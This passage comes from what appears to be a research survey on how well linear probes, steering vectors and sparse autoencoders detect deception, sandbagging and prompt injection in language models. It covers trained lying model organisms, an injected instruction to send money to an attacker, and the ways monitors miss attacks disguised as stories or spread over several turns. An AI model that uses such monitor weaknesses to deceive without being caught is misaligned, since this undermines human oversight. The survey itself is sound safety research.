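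Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their method caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the paper. The code set the threshold from single-token scores pooled across all the calibration texts, whereas the paper described using one average score per text. With the threshold set as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2%. Mohsin and Rahman report that these probes also flag honest text that merely discusses deception, which would be expected if the probes learned from an instruction that mentions dishonesty. A false-alarm rate measured on everyday requests would not reveal this problem, because such requests rarely touch on deception.

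von Klinski and colleagues tested several such probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They wrote 15 of these characters, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each, and collected a false answer given in character and a true answer given as an ordinary assistant. In this form, the system prompt (the developer's text at the start of the conversation) predicts perfectly whether the answer is true. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had written each of them there. A probe that reads only the prompt can't do better than 0.5 on this second test.

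On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on true statements fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe by Cundy and Gleave, trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt, fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. We would expect this if the first probe relied on the prompt and the second did not. But an older probe by Zou and colleagues, with almost the same training data as the first, fell only from 0.92 to 0.82, so differences in training data cannot fully explain the results.

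Reading the prompt also can't explain scores well below 0.5. One probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell to 0.33, so it tended to rank true and false answers the wrong way round. von Klinski and colleagues suspect that some probes detect disobedience, a confound that remains when the prompt is kept the same. When a flat-earther's prompt precedes a true answer, for example, that answer disobeys the prompt. To test this, they asked simple sums and told the model to use square brackets, then compared a correct answer that disobeyed, in round brackets, with a wrong answer that obeyed. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and Cundy and Gleave's scored 0.03.

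Their own probe avoids this because its training data includes questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, and labels each answer by whether it is factually correct. It scored 0.98 with the shared character prompt and 1.00 on the brackets. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because they designed the training data to break exactly that link. The result on characters is better evidence, though it depends on their decision to count a claim as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who regards playing a flat-earther as fiction could say that a probe is right not to flag it.

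Another approach is to remove the words that state the behaviour, as Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) did in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*. Mohsin and Rahman report that this lowered the probes' AUROC by 10 to 30 points, and that probes trained on generic contrasts scored only 0.50 to 0.57 on a behaviour trained into the model's weights. A probe that started near 1 would still be well above chance after such a drop, so it must use something besides those words. Deletion also gives the probe text unlike anything in its training data, which could lower its score even if it had never relied on the deleted words.

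### Perfect transfer from a shared template

A probe that works on a new subject may still rely on a shortcut. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 12 facts from each of three subjects (geography, science and history). Nyoma trained a linear probe on lies about one subject and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.00 for all six pairings of training and test subject.

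Every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that recognises the proposal would transfer perfectly to any subject. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned this difference and suggests testing it on lies obtained in another way. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which is also consistent with the probe detecting wording, since wording is available from the earliest layers. For a related measure, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones, and the separation remained. This rules out length as the explanation, but the two templates still differed in wording.

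In a further test across model families, Nyoma reports a mean AUROC of 0.82 when the format of the lying prompts also changes. This is some evidence that the probes learned more than one template. But the new prompts still request lies, and if every lying model in both formats received such a request and no honest model did, the test can't show whether the probes detect the request or the lie.

Nyoma also uses a bluffing game in which the model must invent a lie and make the user believe it to win. The comparison prompt asks the model to help a teammate. The bluffing prompt no longer supplies the false answer, but it still asks for deception, which the comparison prompt does not.

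### Probes that learned the position of an attack

The same problem can occur even when a probe is supposed to detect the instruction itself. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email or web page that an AI agent may read, such as an order to send money to the attacker's account. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined probes that try to detect these injections before the agent acts.

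One study collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of four applications, including a bank and an office workspace. In the standard training data, the positives are moments when an agent has just read a prompt injection, and the negatives are the other moments in the same runs. Injections in AgentDojo come at predictable points and usually make the text longer. A classifier with no access to the model, using only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text length, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, but since position and length alone can produce a high score on this test, such a score doesn't show that a probe detects injections.

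Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes by putting a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications represented in the training data, the standard probes tended to score the attack above its twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87 across the six models. The probes had therefore learned something about injections, but at the default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

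They then added clean runs, twins and look-alikes to the training data, along with attacks stripped of their formatting. False alarms fell to 17% on twins and 11% on look-alikes. The same type of classifier, trained on the standard data, still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes, so most of the improvement came from the data. The probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes when they added only twins to the standard data, but 12% when they added only look-alikes. The activations already contained the necessary information. The old and new probes all scored near 1.00 in the standard evaluation.

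The remedy worked less well in applications outside the probe's training data. False alarms stayed low there, but at the default threshold the new probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Its scores were lower overall, so the threshold needed to change too. Even in applications it was trained on, the new probe may succeed partly by detecting the attacker's account details, since AgentDojo reuses one account per application.

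### Why unrequested deception is hard to label

Training deception probes on lies that nobody requested would be simpler, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few they can label with confidence. Developers train assistants to be honest, so experimenters often put them in stories that encourage lying. One such prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but surrounded the denial with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing fiction, in which case it did not intend to mislead anyone.

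Other prompts seem to change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. When the prompt instead contained a story like the secret agent's, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. The two kinds of prompt look alike, and a researcher who labelled every false statement under both as deceptive would probably be mixing statements the model takes to be true with ones it doesn't.

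Labels taken from the chain of thought have a problem closely related to the confound with instructions. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, every positive example contains a written statement of intent, and a detector of those statements will do as well as a detector of deception. Any deception without such a statement is labelled negative.

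A more direct way to remove the confound is to give every model the same prompt and let it choose whether to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on deception that a model chose under an identical prompt, as Mohsin and Rahman describe. If the prompts are identical, a probe that reads only the prompt performs at chance. However, the choice is not random. If the topic varies between cases, a model might deceive more often on topics where the truth is embarrassing, and a probe could then learn the topic. The text the model writes after choosing will also differ between deceptive and honest responses.

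### Checking what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues removed the instruction by training the lie into the weights. They used 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. One of them assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make it, they ran an ordinary model with a system prompt describing this behaviour, deleted the prompt from the transcripts, and trained the model on what was left.

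Such training changes what a model says but not necessarily what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. When training their own models, they discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the training transcripts included reasoning, a model might write down the belief without holding it, so they also looked for its effects on new tasks. For example, the French translation of "I went" can reveal the speaker's gender, so it can show what the model assumes about the user. In such tests, models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

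This verification is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the tests can only include lies that some method already detects. Here that method was reading the chain of thought, which helps explain why a second model reading the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies, and guessing gets 0.5.

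Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies, even though they refitted it for each model organism. Part of the drop came from the threshold, since the probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Their own "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

In a further test, Cooney and colleagues restored the original system prompt to the ordinary model for the experiments on gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed near chance, so the missing instruction can't be the whole explanation for its failure. The probe may still have been detecting the prompt, because the same prompt applies to questions about gender, where the model lies, and to control questions about things like hair colour, where it is honest. A prompt detector would therefore also score at chance. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so it must have used more than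 the prompt's presence, and its lower score on the trained version was probably due to the training.

### When detecting an instruction is useful

Mohsin and Rahman point out that a probe that reads instructions is useful precisely when the monitor can't see those instructions, for instance because an attacker has hijacked the agent or slipped an instruction into its input. If a company wrote all the prompts and nothing else could reach the model, the company could search the prompts for the instruction and would not need a probe.

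Prompt injection is the most practical case. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already runs probes for it across many of its products. Kale and Vishwanath's own probe, with a threshold set on normal traffic in familiar applications, flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs with the main type of injection, so even a perfect injection detector would raise most of its alarms on runs in which the agent had not obeyed. Those alarms would be false positives if the probe were used to detect misbehaviour.

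Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector picks up something correlated with lying, which would make it useful as one auditing tool among many even if it were only moderately accurate. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach for current methods. A probe that detects instructions can contribute to the weak hope, but it doesn't help with a model that deceives without being instructed to.

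### The condition for this failure

For a detector that responds only to an instruction, performance in a target setting depends on how the instruction and the behaviour occur together there. Let I = 1 mean that the instruction is present and D = 1 that the model deceives, and let P* again stand for the target setting. Then

recall = P*(I = 1 | D = 1)

false-alarm rate = P*(I = 1 | D = 0)

If a probe reads only the instruction to deceive, and the model deceives exactly when instructed to, the probe's recall is 1 and its false-alarm rate is 0. No test drawn from the same setting can reveal what it has learned. In other settings, the false-alarm rate rises when the model refuses an instruction to deceive, and recall falls when it deceives without being instructed to. A real probe usually reads a mixture of things, so its errors will be less extreme, but the same reasoning applies if it reads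 a position in the conversation or a shared template.

A company can estimate the false-alarm rate by counting how many of its honest runs contain such an instruction. To estimate recall, it needs cases of deception, including some that nobody requested.

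## Probes and steering directions when the inputs change

A probe trained on plain answers may misclassify answers written in a pirate's voice, and one trained on short prompts may miss an attack buried in a million tokens of code. In both cases evaluators see a detector that used to work and no longer does, but the causes can be quite different.

### How a fitted direction fails

A linear probe scores an activation vector h by w·h + b, and w stays fixed after training. If w mixes the target property with a surface feature, as in the probes that learned an instruction, the probe ranks examples less accurately once the two are no longer correlated. For example, if a model lies enthusiastically in the training data, a probe for lying may partly detect enthusiasm. If a new prompt then makes the model's honest answers enthusiastic too, the probe may score them as more likely to be lies.

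The network may also encode the property differently in the new inputs. Suppose that in training, false answers differed from honest ones only by raising one entry of h. If they now raise another entry instead, which the probe gives no weight because it never varied in training, the probe can't detect them and its AUROC is 0.5. If they lower the original entry, they score below honest answers and the AUROC is 0. Training a new probe on the new inputs would fix either problem.

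Finally, all the scores may move together. If the new inputs add the same vector s to every activation, then

w·(h + s) + b = (w·h + b) + w·s

and each score changes by the same amount, w·s. Suppose ten honest episodes score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8, five deceptive ones score 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0, and the threshold is 2. The probe makes no mistakes. If every score rises by 1, four of the ten honest episodes exceed the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 40%. If every score falls by 1, no deceptive episode exceeds it and recall is zero. The AUROC is 1 throughout, because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

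Moving the threshold by the same amount restores perfect performance. A company can do this without examples of deception by scoring honest episodes from the new setting and picking the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate it wants. This will not help if the probe has also stopped ranking deceptive episodes above honest ones, and the company can't detect that from honest episodes alone.

### Changes of style

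Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how well deception probes work when the style changes. The study used Google's open Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the answer. Researchers commonly report an AUROC above 0.96 for such probes on clean tests, and Kumar's reached at least 0.998.

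Kumar then added a line to both prompts asking for one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean, robotic or sarcastic, and applied the same probe to the new answers. Performance fell at every model size, and at 27B it was no better than guessing. Kumar argues that the probes relied on differences in tone and wording between lying and honest answers, and that larger models overwrite those differences because they follow a style instruction more faithfully.

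In a second experiment, on the 4B and 27B models, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four.

| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, clean test | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| First experiment, average of eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, four unseen styles, plain training data | not tested | 0.916 | not tested | 0.921 |
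| Second experiment, four unseen styles, styled training data | not tested | 0.979 | not tested | 0.983 |

With styled training data, the probes did about equally well on the two models. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole decline with size. The third row of the table makes this doubtful, because in the second experiment the probes trained only on plain answers also did about equally well on both models. The decline had therefore disappeared before Kumar added any styled data. Kumar had also switched from layer 27 to layer 34 for the 27B model, which may account for much of the rise from 0.485 to 0.921. Only the rise from about 0.92 to 0.98 can be credited to the styled data.

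The choice of layer matters here because scores on the clean test barely differed between layers. Beyond the first 30% of each network, every layer had an AUROC above 0.996. Choosing the best layer by such small differences is close to choosing at random with respect to robustness, so repeating the procedure on another model could produce either a fragile probe or a fairly robust one.

Even the improved probe may be responding to the instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, and the original probe scored these as high as the successful lies. The styled prompts still contained the instruction, so the new probe could have learned to recognise it in any style. Kumar considers this the more likely interpretation.

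Changing the kind of deception reduced the probes' performance more than changing the style did. At 27B, a probe trained on the factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples in which the model contradicts its own belief, meaning it mostly ranked the two groups in the wrong order. A probe trained on those examples reached 1.00. Kumar takes this as evidence that different kinds of deception correspond to different directions. Another possible explanation is that some feature of the wording goes with deception in one data set and with honesty in the other.

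### Choosing which directions to keep

If a probe fails because it gives weight to surface features, removing those features before training should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

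A component with a lot of variation need not have much to do with deception. Kumar's linear probe, which uses a single direction w, reached an AUROC of 0.998. The first component alone reached only 0.61 to 0.80, and Kumar concluded from this that deception doesn't lie along a single direction. But the lower score shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor choice of w. The failure of probes to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against one universal direction.

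Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four data sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a probe on the full activations from one data set, which contains role-playing scenarios, and tested it on the other three. In two of these, a simulated stock trader hides insider trading, either in its report to its manager or when the manager asks about it directly. In the third, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the direct questions and 0.606 on sandbagging.

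They then took the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data and searched for a subset that transfers to each target data set. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target, fitting the weights only on role-playing data. They ended up with 8 to 15 components, depending on the target. On examples held back from the search, the AUROC was 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. So the role-playing data contained directions that worked on the other two data sets, but the ordinary probe had not relied on them enough.

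The search needs labelled examples of deception from the target, which a company usually lacks, so Yoo and Skapars tried to choose components using only the role-playing data. Choosing the components with the most variation did not work on the reports or on sandbagging, and neither did choosing those the original probe weighted most heavily. The heavily weighted components seemed to represent details of the role-playing scenarios.

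Their best method used a language model as a judge. For each component, it read the eight examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast in words, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should carry over to other situations. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both of two runs and trained a new probe on those. This raised the AUROC on the reports from 0.706 to 0.881, which closes 78% of the gap to the search that used target labels:

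(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78

On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. On the direct questions, there was little room to improve, so that result is weak evidence about the method.

The sandbagging result is still too weak for a monitor, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information. Probes trained on the target data with the same 100 components reached 0.869 on sandbagging and 0.936 on the reports, though they could have learned surface features of their own data sets. The components found by the search are somewhat better evidence, because their weights came from a different data set. These results come from one model and one source data set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses any of the components when it deceives.

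### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Inputs can also change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, paired each question with both answers, and fitted a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Supplying both answers let them measure how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

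The probe worked well on new questions. Lampinen and colleagues then put a short exchange before each question, in which the user declares that today is opposite day and the model gives a couple of wrong answers. After this exchange, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. It might have been tracking the answer that fits the context, which is normally the true one. So the researchers added the opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled by what is actually true, and obtained a direction that also worked on opposite day.

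This direction reversed too, in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. General science questions scored roughly as before, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the false answers now scored higher. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues used the margin

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over the questions q

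where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the true answer and a⁻ the false one. If a conversation raised or lowered all the scores equally, the change would cancel in each difference, so a negative margin can't come from a simple shift. In the consciousness conversation there was some shift as well, since all answers moved towards "false", but the order of the answers also reversed.

It made little difference whether the model had written its side of the conversation or Lampinen and colleagues had pasted in a script. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its representations follow that role, which need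 not mean that its beliefs have changed.

Whether this counts as a method failure depends on what the probe is for. The model answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly before the chakra conversation and none of them afterward. A probe meant to predict which answer the model will present as true could be working properly. But if the same probe were used as a lie detector, it would fail to flag false statements just when the model had started making them. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because a feature's name is useful only if the feature means the same thing throughout a text.

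The probe's training data was more varied than most and included opposite-day examples, but the probe still failed on role-play. More conversations in the training data might help. Lampinen and colleagues always fitted their probes on general questions, so their results do not show whether some other direction still tracks the truth about chakras after the conversation. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B model and nearly absent in the 4B model. This suggests tests on small models may miss it, though the 4B model may just be worse at following a long conversation.

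### Attacks in very long inputs

Most of these experiments use a few hundred examples and no real users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulties Google DeepMind had in building probes for its commercial Gemini models. The probes check users' prompts for requests that would help with a cyberattack. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long, but users can send about a million. To test the probes on long inputs, the team placed harmful requests before, after or among whole repositories of computer code. They built harmless inputs, averaging over 900,000 tokens, in much the same way.

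A probe scores every token, and the simplest way to get one score for the whole prompt is to average them. This can fail even if the direction w still separates attack tokens from other tokens as well as before. Suppose that each token of an attack scores 3, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 100 attack tokens and 100 others averages 1, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 attack tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is about −0.9996, while a harmless prompt of that length averages −1. A threshold between the two would work in principle, but ordinary differences between repositories would probably change the average by more than 0.0004.

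An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average, but it had nearly the same problem. Kramár and colleagues tried to fix this both by training an attention probe on long inputs and by changing how probes trained on short inputs combine their scores.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
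| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long-context training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average in the best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-trained, highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

Training on long inputs worked but cost 22 times as much. The window method did almost as well using only short training data. It averages the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so the rest of the prompt doesn't lower an attack's score. Using the highest-scoring single tokens instead caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless inputs, because with a million tokens there are many chances for a harmless one to score high.

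The window method worked on long inputs without being trained on them, so the signal it detects in short attacks must also be present in long ones, and the plain average must have been losing it. The published figures don't show how much of the loss a new threshold could have recovered, because they are error rates at a threshold that Kramár and colleagues chose on short inputs. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs but missed 88% of attacks. This would happen if all its scores had fallen together, but also if they had collapsed into a narrow band below the threshold.

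The window probe, which combines scores differently, still missed 26% of attacks that develop over several conversation turns, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

### When steering pushes the wrong way

Steering adds a multiple of a direction, αv, to the activations, so it needs no threshold. It can still fail on new inputs because the vector's effect depends on the rest of the computation. For small α, steering changes a measure of the output by approximately α(g·v), where g is the slope of that measure with respect to the activations and varies from input to input. If v = (1, −0.5), the change is 0.5α for an input with g = (1, 1) and −0.3α for one with g = (0.2, 1), so the same vector moves the measure in opposite directions on the two inputs.

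In an early large test, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, and two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each data set, they computed a steering vector from the difference between average activations, added it at seven strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference for answers that show the behaviour rose with strength. On several data sets, steering reduced this preference for almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the training data contained equal numbers of each.

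Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Steering tended to work well on the same data sets before and after the change, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but its effect was weaker on average after the change. Steering carried over best between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

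They also found that steering tended to work on the same data sets in both models, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The rank correlation was 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. If steering fails for some behaviour in one model, that is a reason to expect it to work poorly in another, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

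Later work suggests why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 such data sets on the same Llama model. The steering vector is the average of the activation differences between the two answers in each pair. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. When they pointed in many directions, the average described few of them well. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of answers were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with successful steering in several model families, even after controlling for the main confounders.

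Anyone can compute these measures before steering a model, and a bad result is a useful warning. A good result is less informative about a new setting, because the measures come from the training examples. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that someone has found *the* direction for a behaviour, and vectors that perform equally well in the source setting could perform quite differently in the target setting.

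Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 whose steering effect reversed after one conversation. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "no" to the questions about chakras. Steering still worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a team that tested only that conversation would not have found the reversal.

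### What follows from a repair

If retraining a probe on new data fixes its failure and the model hasn't changed, the activations must already have contained some usable signal. The failure came from how people trained the probe, so it should recur wherever they train probes on similarly narrow data, including on other models. The old probe's failure is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't represent the property. A failed fix doesn't show that the signal is missing either, because a different fix might work.

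Training data can be varied in one respect and narrow in another. Kumar's styled data varied the tone but kept the instruction to lie. The opposite-day examples varied the instruction but included no long role-play. To predict where a repaired probe will fail next, one can list the differences between its training data and the target, then look for features that the training data never varied independently of the label. For instance, a probe trained on web pages in one format may fail after a redesign.

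The dilution in long prompts is instead caused by averaging, so it can affect any probe that averages over a long input with a short relevant passage, whatever the model or the property. One example is an agent's run of several hundred steps with one deceptive message. Adding more short examples of deception to the training data would not help, however varied they were.

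## Sparse autoencoders and the limits of their features

Many of the probes discussed so far failed because their labelled examples were too narrow. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that problem because they learn a dictionary of features without labels. If these features were the concepts the model uses, an auditor could find the one for deception and check whether it is ever active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that some researchers have hoped to list every feature of a model in this way and so verify, for example, that it will never lie.

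### What a low loss establishes

SAE training, as described earlier, balances the error in the reconstruction x̂ against the total strength of the active features. It minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and is never negative. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths for each vector, setting the rest to zero.

A low loss shows that a few features, at modest strengths, are enough to rebuild the activations. To conclude that these features are the model's own concepts, we would also need to know that those concepts give the lowest possible loss, that no other dictionary does equally well, and that training found the minimum. The loss formula guarantees none of these conditions, and it doesn't include the model's output, so a feature can lower the loss without affecting anything the model does.

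### General features with gaps in them

An SAE can lower its loss by misrepresenting the model's concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) illustrates this with spelling. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The token "short" has both properties, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each concept needs both at strength 1, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if the dictionary entry for "short" is (1, 1), that feature can reconstruct the activation alone, for a penalty of λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the second dictionary. In it, the feature for "starts with S" responds to other words that start with S but not to "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

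They also prove a more general version. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption), let p₁₁ be the probability that both concepts are present, and let p₁₀ be the probability that only the general one is. The expected sum of the two strengths is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises, provided that the concepts ever occur together. In their toy model, the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. Complete absorption therefore lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE they trained on this data did learn absorbed features. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly. The proof lets dictionary entries grow longer than 1, which standard training forbids, but this makes little difference. With entries of length 1, the "short" feature would need a strength of √2, or about 1.41,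 which is still less than 2.

Absorption also occurs in real models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. Instead, a feature for the word "short" activated, and its dictionary entry contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off this feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the first-letter component from the entry, switching off the feature had little effect.

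"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over. The paper tested only spelling, where the right answers are easy to check, so the rate for a concept like deception is unknown.

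Absorption should recur in any language model because it is caused by the sparsity penalty combined with concepts that nest inside one another. The gaps will differ between dictionaries. For example, a feature for false statements could miss the software agent's false test reports if the dictionary also has a narrower feature for those. To find that gap, an analyst would need labelled examples of false test reports, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

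### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Several dictionaries can also fit the same activations equally well. If activations are spread evenly in all directions across a plane, four entries pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct them as well as the same four rotated by 45 degrees, so training could end with either set.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, changing only the random seed. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder vectors and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine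 seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 in an automated test, well above the average of 0.72. The algorithm had paired it with an unrelated feature that responds to characters inside longer words.

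Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design with the sparsity penalty in the formula above. Paulo and Belrose found that this design gave more stable features than TopK. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss function, which has many local minima.

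*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes the problem look less serious. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear when an SAE is trained with another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, SAEs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional spaces but divided them into different features. However, an auditor may care about a rare concept, which seems more likely to be among the unstable features.

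This problem also comes from the training objective, so it should recur in other models, especially with large dictionaries. If one dictionary has no deception feature, that is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such concept. Agreement between SAEs can also mislead if they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so another team's success in matching features between its layers may depend on that.

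### Interpretable features in an untrained network

Dictionaries have too many features for people to label them all, so researchers usually use a language model. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, a model uses it to predict whether the marked tokens in new passages activate the feature. Many researchers take a high score as a sign that the SAE has found something meaningful.

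In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

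The control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives the same word a recognisable vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single word, and "responds to the word *percent*" is an easy explanation to get right. Heap and colleagues checked how specific the features were using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over tokens t

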